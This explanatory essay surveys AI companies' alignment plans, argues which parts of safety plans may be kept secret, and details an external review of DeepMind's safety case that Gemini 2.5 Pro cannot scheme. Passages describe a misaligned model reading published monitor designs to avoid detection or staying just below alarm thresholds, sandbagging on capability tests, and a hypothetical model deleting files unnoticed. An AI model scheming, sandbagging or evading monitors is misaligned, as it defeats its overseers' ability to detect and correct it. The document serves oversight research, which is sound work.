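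Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded their team of about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it had never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more. The sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

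One source told Kahn that OpenAI had never explained how it would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of it in the last year. The promise had looked like the most concrete part of the plan, but outsiders could not have checked whether OpenAI was keeping it, because they did not know how much computing power the company had secured or how much the team was using.

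OpenAI told Axios that it would integrate the work of its long-term safety team more deeply with its other research, and that it had begun to do so weeks earlier (*OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, then described an approach based much more on testing models under development than on finding theoretical ways to make future models safe. Outsiders could not tell from these statements whether the team's research had been going well.

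### Conjecture's cognitive emulation

In *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), the London AI company Conjecture proposed building "boundable" systems rather than trying to align an AGI directly. "Boundable" roughly means that a system's makers can predict the limits of what it will do. Most companies train one huge neural network whose reasoning nobody fully understands, and Conjecture called such opaque reasoning "Magic". Its own systems would contain as little Magic as possible and reason more like humans, so that people could follow how they reached their answers.

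Conjecture said in its proposal that it would share little technical detail for now, because most other developers were racing to build AI as powerful and general as possible. It offered some of its intuitions instead.

In the comments on Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation*, one reader wrote that the proposal did not give enough detail to judge whether it was good. Others asked what the idea would mean in practice and wanted a concrete line of research. Another reader remarked that if "make non-magical, humanlike systems" were an instruction anyone could follow, there would not be much of an alignment problem left. He was willing to believe that Conjecture had a secret method, but thought the published proposal sounded like a wish.

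Conjecture wrote that people have a lot of experience building safe and beneficial systems that work at human levels of ability. Wei Dai replied that people could not even build companies whose leaders behaved safely, and he included organisations devoted to AI safety. Another reader expected the kind of system Conjecture proposed to be harder to build than an ordinary AGI, and thought a different company would probably build AGI first. A third thought the project should have started seven years earlier.

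Some readers defended Conjecture's proposal. One valued it because it was not obviously bad and was very different from other approaches. Another doubted that Conjecture would succeed but thought the company understood the difficulty. He preferred its plan to OpenAI's, which he summed up as making the Magic safe by trial and error.

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation*, a later description on the company's website, makes the idea more concrete. It contrasts a system built around one general model with one built from components. The company would train models for specific, predictable tasks, use large language models sparingly, and automate real business processes before moving on to harder ones. An outside expert could test part of this by asking Conjecture's engineers to predict what such a system would do and comparing their predictions with the results. It would be harder to judge whether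 the method would still work as the systems became more capable.

### Safe Superintelligence

A month after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced that the company had one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence. They planned to treat safety and capability together as technical problems, and to advance capability as fast as possible while making sure that safety stayed ahead. They did not explain how they would measure either one or know which was ahead.

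Investors had valued the company at about $32 billion by April 2025, but by the end of that year it had published no technical account of its method. The fullest public source was an interview Sutskever gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He suggested it might be easier to build an AI that cares about all sentient life than one that cares only about humans. He also said he now saw more value in releasing powerful AI gradually, so that people could see what it was like. But when Patel asked about one of the central technical questions, how people learn so reliably from so few examples, Sutskever replied that he had many opinions and could not discuss them freely.

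Experts do not know what the company's method is, so they cannot say whether it is right or how far it depends on future discoveries, though they can debate whether an AI should care about all sentient life.

### Google DeepMind's long paper

In April 2025 Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Rohin Shah and colleagues. It is about 145 pages long and far more detailed than any of the plans above. It covers harms severe enough to damage humanity and divides them into four groups: misuse by people, misalignment, honest mistakes by an AI, and "structural" risks, which arise from interactions among many people and AI systems. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment and largely leaves the other two aside.

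DeepMind proposes to counter misuse by testing models for dangerous abilities, limiting who can use those abilities, watching for attempts to abuse them, and protecting the models from theft. It proposes two defences against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, partly by having AI systems help people judge its work. For example, two AIs could argue about an answer in front of a human judge. The second, in case training fails, is to monitor the model and restrict its access to other systems, much as a firm guards against a disloyal employee. OpenAI's 2022 plan concentrated on training and included little about containing a model that turned out to be misaligned.

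DeepMind also states the assumptions behind its plan:

- Developers will go on building AI in roughly the current way for the foreseeable future.
- AI will not stop improving when it reaches human ability.
- Nobody knows when very powerful AI will arrive. It could plausibly come by 2030, so DeepMind favours safety methods that it could put to use quickly.
- AI may speed up AI research, and progress may then become much faster.
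- AI will not suddenly become far more capable without a large increase in computing power or research effort.

An outside expert can see how the plan depends on each of these assumptions. The last one, that progress will be gradual relative to the effort put in, lets DeepMind test its methods on weaker systems before relying on them for stronger ones. Progress could still be fast in calendar time. If AI did much of the research, the total effort could grow very fast, and DeepMind might have only weeks between a warning sign and a dangerous system. OpenAI's plan had also depended on gradual progress, but mentioned it only in a list of limitations.

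DeepMind's paper drew more specific criticism. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told TechCrunch that AGI was too ill-defined to evaluate rigorously. DeepMind defines AGI as a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, but it would still have to decide which tasks to count and how to test them. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at Oxford, thought it more realistic to worry about AI models learning from errors that earlier models had left online. Because she objected to DeepMind's priorities, a longer paper would not have answered her criticism.

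DeepMind acknowledges that its plan describes an approach and leaves many research problems open. For example, it does not yet know how well an AI debate would help a human judge when both AIs are far more capable than the judge. The plan is much more detailed than OpenAI's 2022 plan but still depends on research that nobody has done.

### Relying on AI to solve alignment

OpenAI's plans depended most heavily on future discoveries, because they relied on AI to make those discoveries. The main reason for planning this way, according to Carlsmith, is that making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of difficult work in very little time, and human researchers are slow and few. If a company could safely build AI that did alignment research as well as the best human experts, it could do at least as well as people would have alone, and much faster.

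Critics' case against handing alignment over to AI applies whatever technique a company uses. A company that does this is admitting that it does not expect to solve the problem in time by itself. It also does not know how hard the problem is, and nobody has ever used its method for anything comparable. In most fields, engineers would treat each of these as a reason to be less confident. If failure could mean human extinction, the company needs strong evidence before it goes ahead, and a list of promising early results falls well short of that.

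A company could accept these criticisms and still go ahead, arguing that a less careful rival would otherwise do so first. But that is an argument about competition, which experts in machine learning are not especially qualified to judge. The company should at least state it openly, because readers may otherwise take the plan as a claim that the method is safe.

Early results are also hard to interpret. In 2022 Leike called the alignment of existing models "easy mode". He thought that success there, though encouraging, did not show that researchers would succeed with AI more intelligent than people. He now works at Anthropic, and in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* he says that researchers are still on easy mode, since their models "aren't really superhuman yet". His colleague Evan Hubinger agrees that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems more intelligent than humans,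 and that nobody has yet seen how well current methods would work on it. Another researcher, David Dalrymple, has found today's models better aligned than he expected, but still estimates the existential risk from AI at 5% or more.

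## Which reasons for keeping a plan secret hold up?

MIRI and Conjecture kept research private partly because they worried about what other AI developers would do with it. Companies have also cited misuse by criminals, their commercial interests and the security of their systems. Several of these are good reasons, but most apply to only part of a plan. A reason for keeping something off the internet also may not justify hiding it from a reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

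The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, pointed out that an AI project can share its source code, scientific ideas, data, safety techniques, capabilities, goals or plans, and that sharing one of these need not reveal much about the others. He thought openness about safety techniques seemed "unambiguously good" as long as it did not lead to too much openness of other kinds, and he generally welcomed openness about goals and about how a project is run. He was much more worried about openness with code and scientific ideas. He called his analysis tentative, and he had no data on what happens when companies publish.

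### Misuse

A publication may teach criminals or terrorists something they could not have worked out themselves, but it may also help the people trying to stop them. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) proposed a way to judge which side gains more.

Shevlane and Dafoe first consider how much publication would help attackers. It makes little difference if attackers would have found the knowledge anyway, or if they lack the skill or money to use it. It most helps those who can apply an idea but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe then ask whether the knowledge is new to defenders, how many people would start working on a defence, whether a good defence is possible, and how hard it would be to put in place everywhere.

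The case for secrecy is stronger in some fields than in others. Publishing a software flaw, after warning the software's maker, often helps defenders, because programmers can often fix it within weeks and send the repair to users automatically. Publishing uranium enrichment research in the 1960s, such as a centrifuge design, would have helped countries make bombs without helping their neighbours protect themselves.

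Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, partly because AI can be used to exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They also did not accept the common excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, arguing that researchers should ask what decision they would want their whole field to make.

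This conclusion is about research that people could misuse, which most of a safety plan is not. A forger learns nothing useful from a company's promise to stop using a model that fails a certain test. Shevlane and Dafoe also left the wider benefits of publishing out of their calculation, including the main benefit of publishing a safety plan, which is that outsiders can hold the laboratory to account. They did note that outsiders need some view of a laboratory's work to do this.

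The risk of misuse is still a strong reason for withholding a few passages. If a company tests whether its model can help someone make a dangerous virus, the questions and correct answers might serve as instructions for making one. The company should keep them from the public and from most reviewers, since a handful of specialists can judge whether the test is sound.

### Racing and trade secrets

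Suppose the leading company finishes building an advanced AI and then needs six months to design and test a way of controlling it. With a year's lead, it can take that time. If its rivals have the same code and ideas, they may be only weeks behind. The more rivals are that close, the more likely one is to go ahead without the safeguards. Bostrom thought this was an important argument against openness about code and science. A company in a close race would also struggle to accept a safe system that ran much more slowly than an unsafe one.

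Protecting a company's lead justifies secrecy only if the company would use that lead to be careful. Outsiders cannot check whether it would unless they see some of the plan, including what would make the company pause.

Most statements of goals and assumptions would not help a rival build anything. Safety techniques are harder to classify because some of them also improve the product. Training with human feedback, for example, was part of OpenAI's alignment plan, and it also made the company's models more appealing to users. A company could want to share such a method to improve safety, but worry that doing so would help competitors improve their products.

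Secrecy can also make a race worse. Bostrom suggested that openness about goals might build trust, since companies that expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to cut corners to beat it. He also thought that secrecy might achieve little if advanced AI was still far off, because the ideas would spread anyway before the final stage of the race. A company would then give up little by being open early, but if it could still become secretive later, its early openness would not be a credible promise to share the benefits of AI.

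Revealing a company's spending can provoke its rivals more than revealing its ideas. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn that if a company announces a large shift of computing power towards using AI models in its own research, its rivals may feel they have to do the same. They recommend that companies publish a rough summary and give the exact figures to regulators, or to outside reviewers under a confidentiality agreement.

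The usual commercial argument for trade secrets is that if competitors can copy research at once, a company may not recover its cost and so will do less of it. Bostrom took this argument seriously but listed several incentives to do research that would remain without secrecy. Copying takes time, so an inventor keeps a head start. An inventor may also own something that the idea makes more valuable, as a mining company does when it finds a way to reach ore in its own mines. Talented researchers also like to work for employers who let them publish. Bostrom could not say whether a general rule of openness would speed up AI research or slow it down. Even if secrecy does encourage investment, it is doubtful that faster progress would improve safety, because it leaves less time to learn how to control the result.

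Competition is therefore a fair reason for keeping some details from rivals, but reviewers don't have to be rivals. Auditors in other industries routinely handle confidential files, and Charnock and colleagues propose that AI companies use the same sort of secure channels. A reviewer might leak something or later join a competitor, but any employee might do the same. In February 2026 METR publicly described how it protects the confidential information that companies give it.

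### Security weaknesses and the lesson of cryptography

A detailed account of a company's defences may show attackers how to get round them. Charnock and colleagues think the danger depends on the kind of defence. A company can usually describe how it trains a model to behave well, for instance by having it follow written principles, without exposing a particular weakness. Filters and monitoring systems are more sensitive, because someone who knows what a filter looks for can avoid triggering it.

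Researchers at the University of Washington saw something like this with Grover, a fake-news generator they had built to study the threat. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the team used its detector to filter out articles it recognised as Grover's and found the rest harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. A forger with a copy of the detector could filter articles the same way.

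Cryptographers often answer arguments for keeping defences secret with a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883. He argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy has a full description of how it works. Only the key, a short piece of information that users can easily change, should be secret. Designers who follow this rule can publish their ciphers and invite other experts to break them, so they may learn about flaws before an enemy finds them.

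Part of this applies to AI. Staff leave, hackers steal documents, and a determined attacker may learn the general design of a company's safeguards even if the company never publishes it. Safeguards that would fail as soon as that happened are weak, and a reviewer should ask what the company would do after a leak. Secrecy also didn't protect Anthropic from its own mistakes. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of its internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave him access to do this and did not have to publish a description of the systems first.

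The comparison with ciphers fails in other ways:

- Most AI safeguards have no key. The sensitive information is often the safeguard's blind spots, and a company can't change those in a few seconds.
- Repairs may be slow. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy he knew was to replace the whole system of locks, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. A company whose model has a fault from its training may face a similarly expensive repair.
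- Public criticism is a weaker test of an alignment plan. If experts attack a cipher for years without breaking it, that is good evidence that it works. They can't attack a plan for controlling a superintelligence in the same way, because they have no superintelligence to try it on.
- A misaligned model might itself be the attacker. It could read a published description of the monitoring system and use it to avoid detection, a danger that Charnock and colleagues also mention. A cipher does not read about its own weaknesses.

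The last difference gives companies a new reason to be careful about what they put on the internet, where it may become training data. It is a much weaker reason for keeping the information from human reviewers who store it securely. The lesson from cryptography supports publishing the general design and the argument for it, but does not show that a company should publish the exact rules of a filter.

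### Spoiled tests and bad publicity

Publishing a test's questions can make the test useless. Companies train models on text from the internet, so a later model may have seen the answers and do well from memory. In a test of behaviour, a model that recognised the situation might act better than it normally would. A developer could also train a model, deliberately or not, to do well on the published questions without making it any safer.

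Exam boards publish the syllabus, the marking scheme and old papers, but keep the next paper secret. An AI company could likewise publish what each test measures, how it is scored and what counts as failure, with a few retired questions as examples. Reviewers would still need to see the questions in use, because a test can sound sensible in summary and still have bad questions. The company could also publish a hash of the test, as Yudkowsky suggested for predictions, so reviewers could later confirm that nobody had changed it.

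A company can replace test questions if they leak, which makes them more like a cryptographic key than most safeguards are. But good questions take time and money to write, so the company has a reason to limit how many people see them.

Companies may also want secrecy because the truth could embarrass them, though they are less likely to say so. This concern has some merit, because a company that has to publish every fault it finds may stop looking for them. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that reviewers could agree to keep some findings confidential, which might make companies more willing to cooperate. They also think that companies benefit from discovering weaknesses early. This is a reasonable case for private reviews, but embarrassment alone is a poor reason to hide a serious fault from the public indefinitely, since it would justify hiding the findings that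 outsiders most need to know.

### How OpenAI came to publish less

OpenAI's practice has changed a great deal. In its 2018 Charter, a statement of its principles, OpenAI said that it was publishing most of its AI research but expected to publish less in future because of "safety and security concerns". It also expected sharing safety research to become more important. It did not give competition as a reason for publishing less.

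OpenAI first prominently withheld work over fears of misuse in February 2019, with the language model GPT-2. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it announced that it would release only a much smaller version, because people might use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. It published a technical paper but withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. OpenAI admitted that some other researchers could reproduce the model, and said it was not sure the decision was right. It mainly wanted to give people more time to discuss the dangers.

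Some researchers considered the decision a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, feared that it would encourage other large companies to stop publishing, and wanted OpenAI at least to give academic researchers the full model. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first objected that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he argued that the dangers were a reason for openness, because researchers needed such models to prepare defences.

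OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, from a version with 124 million parameters to the full one, with about 1.5 billion. It gave four research organisations earlier access to the larger versions, some of them under a legal agreement. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported minimal evidence of misuse, but warned that they could not easily observe governments or sophisticated criminals. Meanwhile, two students at Brown University had published their own copy, partly to show how easy it was. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who later co-founded Conjecture, also built one but decided against publishing it after talking to other researchers. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy would no longer work, since OpenAI had already described the model and released the smaller versions.

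The episode shows that withholding a model works only for a limited time if other people can build it. It is weaker evidence about whether the original worry was justified, because the full model came out only after others had had months to prepare. We can also learn little from it about withholding plans, because OpenAI was withholding a product that people might misuse, and it explained its reasons at length.

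OpenAI withheld much more in March 2023, when its 98-page *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of GPT-4's size, hardware, training data or training method. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as its reasons. Ilya Sutskever told Fortune (2023) that the main reason was competition. In another interview that week, quoted by Fortune (2023), he said OpenAI's earlier approach had been "flat out" wrong because of how powerful AI would become.

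OpenAI did not explain which reason applied to which detail. Competition could be a reason to withhold all of them. Misuse is a less convincing reason for hiding the hardware, since an ordinary fraudster could not have trained a model like GPT-4 even with a full description. A rival company or a government might have been able to, so the safety argument for hiding the hardware is largely the argument about racing. OpenAI also said it was committed to independent auditing and planned to show further technical details to some outsiders, so it accepted in principle that reviewers could see things that the public could not.

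In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called OpenAI's original fear about GPT-2 "misplaced", though he credited it with leading the company to release its models gradually and learn from how people used them. He wrote that OpenAI deserved an enormous amount of scrutiny and promised to be transparent about changes to its operating principles. But those principles contain no rule about which research or which parts of a safety plan the company will publish.

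Anthropic may remove passages from the risk reports it publishes, but it gave METR the full text for the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. The largest companies have thus accepted that some outsiders may see material withheld from the public. Each company still has wide discretion over what it shows to whom, within limits that some governments have begun to set.

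### Which parts of a plan each reason covers

A company might let its newest model write much of its software. To guard against sabotage, it could have an older, less capable model read everything the new one does and alert an employee when something looks suspicious. The table shows which parts of this plan the company could reasonably keep secret.

| Part of the plan | Reason for withholding it | Who should see it |
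|---|---|---|
| Central claim | None | Everyone |
| Assumptions | Usually none | Everyone |
| Outline of the method | Usually none, unless it would also help rivals improve their products | Everyone, with sensitive details for reviewers only |
| Model architecture | Trade secrets and racing | Reviewers, if the safety argument depends on it |
| Thresholds for stopping | None | Everyone |
| Thresholds for raising an alarm | Security | Reviewers |
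| Test items | Spoiling the test, and sometimes misuse | Reviewers, and the public once the items are out of use and harmless |
| Incident records | Security and privacy | Reviewers in full, and the public in summary |

The plan's central claim is that the older model will catch any sabotage before it does serious harm. One assumption is that the new model cannot hide its intentions from a less capable model. Publishing these two statements would not help a rival or a thief, and nobody outside the organisation could judge the plan without them. The same is true of the outline of the method, which anyone can understand without knowing how the older model decides what is suspicious.

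The architecture, the new model's internal design, is the easiest part to keep secret because a reviewer can often judge the monitoring without it. But suppose the company argues that the model can't plan complicated sabotage without writing down its reasoning, where the monitor can read it. A reviewer would then need to know whether the design lets the model do a lot of reasoning without writing anything. The company could show that part of the design to one or two experts and keep the rest secret.

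Companies use "threshold" for different things. If this company promises to withdraw the new model whenever the monitor misses more than 2% of the sabotage attempts in a test, it can safely publish that figure. It should not publish the exact level of suspicion at which the monitor raises an alarm, because a model with access to that level could stay just below it. Reviewers need both figures, since a company could make its monitor almost useless by setting the alarm level too high.

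The test itself might consist of 300 attempts at sabotage that staff have invented. Reviewers should see them all, to check that they are realistic and that the company has not left out the difficult ones. If a few contain instructions for a serious cyberattack, the company can show those only to specialists.

Incident records are the hardest case. Suppose the new model once deleted some files, and nobody noticed for two days. The company may need to keep the details private until it has repaired the monitor, and to remove customers' names permanently. It can still tell the public soon after the incident that the monitor failed, for how long, and what harm followed. Reviewers should have the full record from the start, because the invented sabotage attempts can't show how well the monitor catches sabotage that nobody planned in advance.

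## What must a plan contain before an expert can judge it?

Even a company that wants to be open may leave out something a reviewer needs. The best evidence of what might be missing is *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, in which a team of six led by Stephen Barrett examined a safety case that Google DeepMind had published in 2025. One round of review took them about four person-months, partly because they had to work out things that DeepMind had not explained.

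The safety case appeared in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Mary Phuong and colleagues. It concerned scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly could not cause severe harm through scheming when used inside the company.

### DeepMind's argument

DeepMind reasoned in four steps:

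1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs two abilities. One is stealth, the ability to act without its overseers noticing. The other is situational awareness, which means knowing what it is and where it is running, and being able to use that knowledge.
2. The model needs only basic situational awareness, but it needs as much stealth as the most skilled humans, because ordinary oversight stops everyone else from sabotaging a company.
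3. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on five tests of stealth and eleven tests of situational awareness.
4. It therefore lacks at least one of the two abilities, and cannot cause severe harm even if it is misaligned.

The conclusion follows if the earlier steps are true. If harm requires both abilities, DeepMind only has to show that one is missing. This also leaves a margin for error, because the conclusion still holds if one set of tests turns out to be wrong.

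The reviewers disputed the first step. They thought a model with stealth but little awareness could still do harm if its users told it what it needed to know, and that a model with awareness but no stealth could do harm openly if the people around it approved. If they were right, DeepMind would have to show that the model lacked both abilities. Even that would not cover accidents, such as an employee giving the model far more access than its task required.

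An argument that a model is unable to cause serious harm works without anyone knowing the model's goals, but it holds only while the model lacks that ability.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases. Robin Bloomfield, one of the six, had developed it with the computer scientist John Rushby. At each step in the hierarchy of claims, the author has to explain in writing why the lower claims or the evidence support the claim above.

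People often leave out the argument that links their evidence to their claim because it seems obvious. DeepMind claimed that its tests reflected the stealth a model would need for real scheming, and attached the tests as evidence. A description of a test cannot show that the test resembles real life, so DeepMind also needed to explain why a model that failed the test would fail in a working company.

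Reviewers search for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a claim if left unanswered. One example is that the model was tested without the tools it will have in use. A general worry that AI is unpredictable is too vague to count, because no particular evidence would answer it. The case's author can respond to a defeater by providing better evidence or narrowing the claim. Otherwise they must accept the remaining risk, estimate its size and explain why it is tolerable.

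The reviewers listed twenty defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already noted. For example, it had acknowledged that an AI may act too fast for people to intervene, and that it had few human results to compare with the model's. DeepMind thought the case would still hold in the near future, but it did not estimate the risks or explain why they were acceptable, so the reviewers considered the case incomplete.

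Safety cases in other industries can be much larger than DeepMind's, which fits in one diagram. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) draws on a 317-element case for a car's adaptive cruise control and a 506-element case for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. DeepMind's smaller case is easier to follow, but reviewers have to guess at the missing parts.

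The six reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they wouldn't influence one another. They then divided up the work to try to prove that the system was unsafe. They did this to offset DeepMind's likely bias towards finding it safe, so the result is not a neutral verdict. The reviewers also judged the case by a method that one of them had helped to invent. Some of the faults they found break that method's rules, but the most serious would be faults under any method.

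### What the reviewers had to supply themselves

The reviewers could not tell what the case was for. The document DeepMind published with Gemini 2.5 Pro cited it, which suggested the company had relied on it when releasing the model. But DeepMind's safety framework later described its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers listed fourteen possible purposes, from supporting a decision to use the model to heading off regulation. They chose to judge the case as support for a decision, a strict standard. If DeepMind meant it only as research, many of the reviewers' complaints matter much less.

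DeepMind's claim was broader in the diagram than in the text. The text was about severe harm caused by scheming, whereas the diagram's wording, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", also covers a misaligned model that does damage without hiding anything. Phuong clarified the intended claim for the reviewers before they started, and they understood the broader wording to be deliberate. They had no regular exchange with DeepMind after that.

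The reviewers had no definition of "severe harm" to work from, so they drew on a New York law and British government guidance, and counted harm as severe if it cost more than $1 billion, killed more than 100 people or injured thousands. DeepMind had left the exact threshold for society to decide in its long 2025 paper on AGI safety. A company can reasonably leave that decision to society and still state the threshold it used.

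The case also lacked a description of the system. DeepMind had mostly tested the model alone, but a working AI agent also has a memory, tools, permissions, monitors, software that plans its tasks, and people who can stop it. The reviewers wrote their own description of the system with eleven components, and DeepMind's tests examined one of them, the language model at the centre. A model that has little information about its surroundings in a short test may get much more from its memory and tools over weeks of work.

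The reviewers also could not tell where the system would be used, who would have access to it, or who would monitor it. "Internal deployment" could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and makes a browser and an operating system that billions of people use. A failure could do far more damage if the system were used across Google.

DeepMind expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors over about four months. The reviewers wanted a measurable limit, such as a test score above which the case would lapse. The case relied on the models lacking the abilities to plan and to understand their circumstances, but DeepMind would be working throughout those months to improve both abilities because customers want them.

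The reviewers noticed most of these problems very early. They wrote that, with closer contact, they might have sent the case back at once and asked for the missing information.

### How far the tests supported the claim

The reviewers weighed the tests by asking how much more likely the results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model without real stealth would fail DeepMind's tests 95% of the time. If a model with real stealth would almost never fail them, failure is strong evidence that the model lacks stealth. But if the tests are so unlike real work that a model with real stealth would also fail 60% of the time, a failure would move someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely only from 50% to about 61% confidence that the model lacked stealth.

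These figures are invented. The reviewers gave their own judgments in words because they thought numbers would be highly subjective and because the tests overlapped. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use. On situational awareness, they also found moderate support for the claim about the particular behaviour DeepMind had tested and weak support for the claim about the wider ability.

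Only two of the five stealth tests gave the reviewers much reason to believe DeepMind's claim. In one, the model had to remove the traces of its actions, and in the other, get past an automatic filter. Two more tests counted slightly against the claim. In one of those, AI models influenced people's decisions without being detected 35% to 56% of the time, though the reviewers thought this measured persuasion more than stealth. The fifth test required long-term planning, so a model could fail it just by planning badly.

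The reviewers counted only about three distinct tests among the eleven tests of situational awareness. In nine of the eleven, the model had to realise that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. A model that understood its situation well could still fail by giving up too soon or using its tools clumsily.

The reviewers also worried that Gemini might have been sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose. DeepMind acknowledged the possibility but took no steps to rule it out. This is a particular problem for a test of situational awareness, because a model that understood its situation would be best able to recognise the test and hide what it knew. The reviewers had no evidence that Gemini had done this, but they argued that poor results establish only a minimum for what a model can do, not the upper limit DeepMind needed.

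### Three counter-cases

The reviewers also wrote three "counter-cases", each arguing that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion. They were not trying to show that Gemini would cause severe harm.

The reviewers' first objection was that DeepMind had asked too much of its tests. For systems that could cause severe harm, engineers often have to show that the chance of failure is around one in a billion. Even with no failures, a tester would need about three billion independent trials that resemble real use to be 95% confident of that. They concluded that nobody can meet such a standard by testing behaviour alone, for AI or for any other critical system. Other industries combine tests with analysis of the design and experience of the system in use.

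No AI developer could meet that standard today, and the reviewers said that the gaps reflected the state of the field more than any failing specific to DeepMind. Even so, if the evidence cannot justify the confidence a decision needs, a developer has to lower its claim or limit what the system can do.

The second counter-case concerned DeepMind's second step, which assumed that ordinary human oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm, and that AI agents would face oversight at least as good. DeepMind's diagram listed "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning. They offered examples of their own. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses of perhaps $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more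 than $460 million after a botched software change.

Neither company's staff were hiding anything, so the examples are weak evidence about scheming. They do count against the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, although Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Overseeing AI may also be harder than overseeing people. An agent can produce more work than anyone has time to read, and thousands of copies of one model may share the same fault. DeepMind itself had listed several of these difficulties.

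The third counter-case was that DeepMind had examined only its product. In aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, regulators also expect evidence about how a company works, including how it controls changes and who can overrule a launch. AI companies update their models often, and test results for one version may not apply to the next. The reviewers also pointed out that a model used inside the company might have access to the software that tests it. DeepMind would then need to show that the software was still sound.

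### What the case did well, and what happened next

The reviewers thanked DeepMind for publishing the case and called it an excellent example for trying out their process. They found its three sabotage scenarios a useful starting point and its tests well described. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of AI companies' tests, also notes the high level of detail and DeepMind's release of the tests for others to use. The reviewers could make such precise criticisms only because DeepMind had published so much. They worried that criticism might discourage other companies from publishing as much.

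DeepMind does not appear to have answered the review publicly. It issued version 3.1 of its safety framework on 17 April 2026, the month the review appeared, but the timing is not evidence that the criticisms influenced it.

Later in the year, two of the reviewers looked at the case from a customer's point of view. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical company whose robots work alongside people. The company wants to use Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software and hopes to rely on DeepMind's safety case, but cannot for three reasons. First, DeepMind's claim covers use inside Google, under Google's oversight, which a customer does not buy along with the model. Second, the company needs to keep losses below $10 million, and the claim covers only far greater harm. Third, several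 defeaters remain unanswered.

Barrett and colleagues concluded that DeepMind had really written a control case, which depends on people and safeguards to restrain the model. They suggested that AI developers state the conditions under which a customer can rely on their safety claims, as suppliers of railway and car components do. They also thought that claiming a model is safe because it is unable to do harm would probably stop working for the most capable models, citing the stealth and awareness that OpenAI's agents showed in the attack on Hugging Face.

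They too found it hard to write a good case. In their draft for the robotics company, they aimed for a one in 10,000 chance of harm without explaining where that figure came from. They listed 18 defeaters to the draft, most of them still unresolved. In the end they changed the hypothetical decision from using the AI to investing in better controls and gathering more evidence.

### What to disclose

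The review ends with several pages of recommendations to AI developers, most of which fit under eight headings. The examples under each heading use the company imagined earlier, which lets its newest model write software while an older model monitors it for sabotage.

- *The decision.* The company should name the decision that rests on its plan. It might be deciding whether the new model can write code that engineers will check, or code that goes straight to customers. Reviewers should demand much stronger evidence for the second. If the plan is only a research sketch, the company should say that too.
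- *The exact claim.* "The older model will catch sabotage" is too vague to test. The company could claim instead that, for the next three months, the older model will flag at least 98% of sabotage attempts before the code reaches a customer. It would also have to define sabotage and state how much harm it is trying to prevent.
- *The system and its surroundings.* Reviewers need to know which versions of the two models the company will use, with which tools, memory and permissions. They also need to know which staff will use the system, what else it can reach, who reads the alerts and who can switch it off. A diagram would help.
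- *The assumptions.* The company may be assuming, for example, that employees will read every alert within an hour. It should give its reasons and identify the assumptions that would do most damage if they were false.
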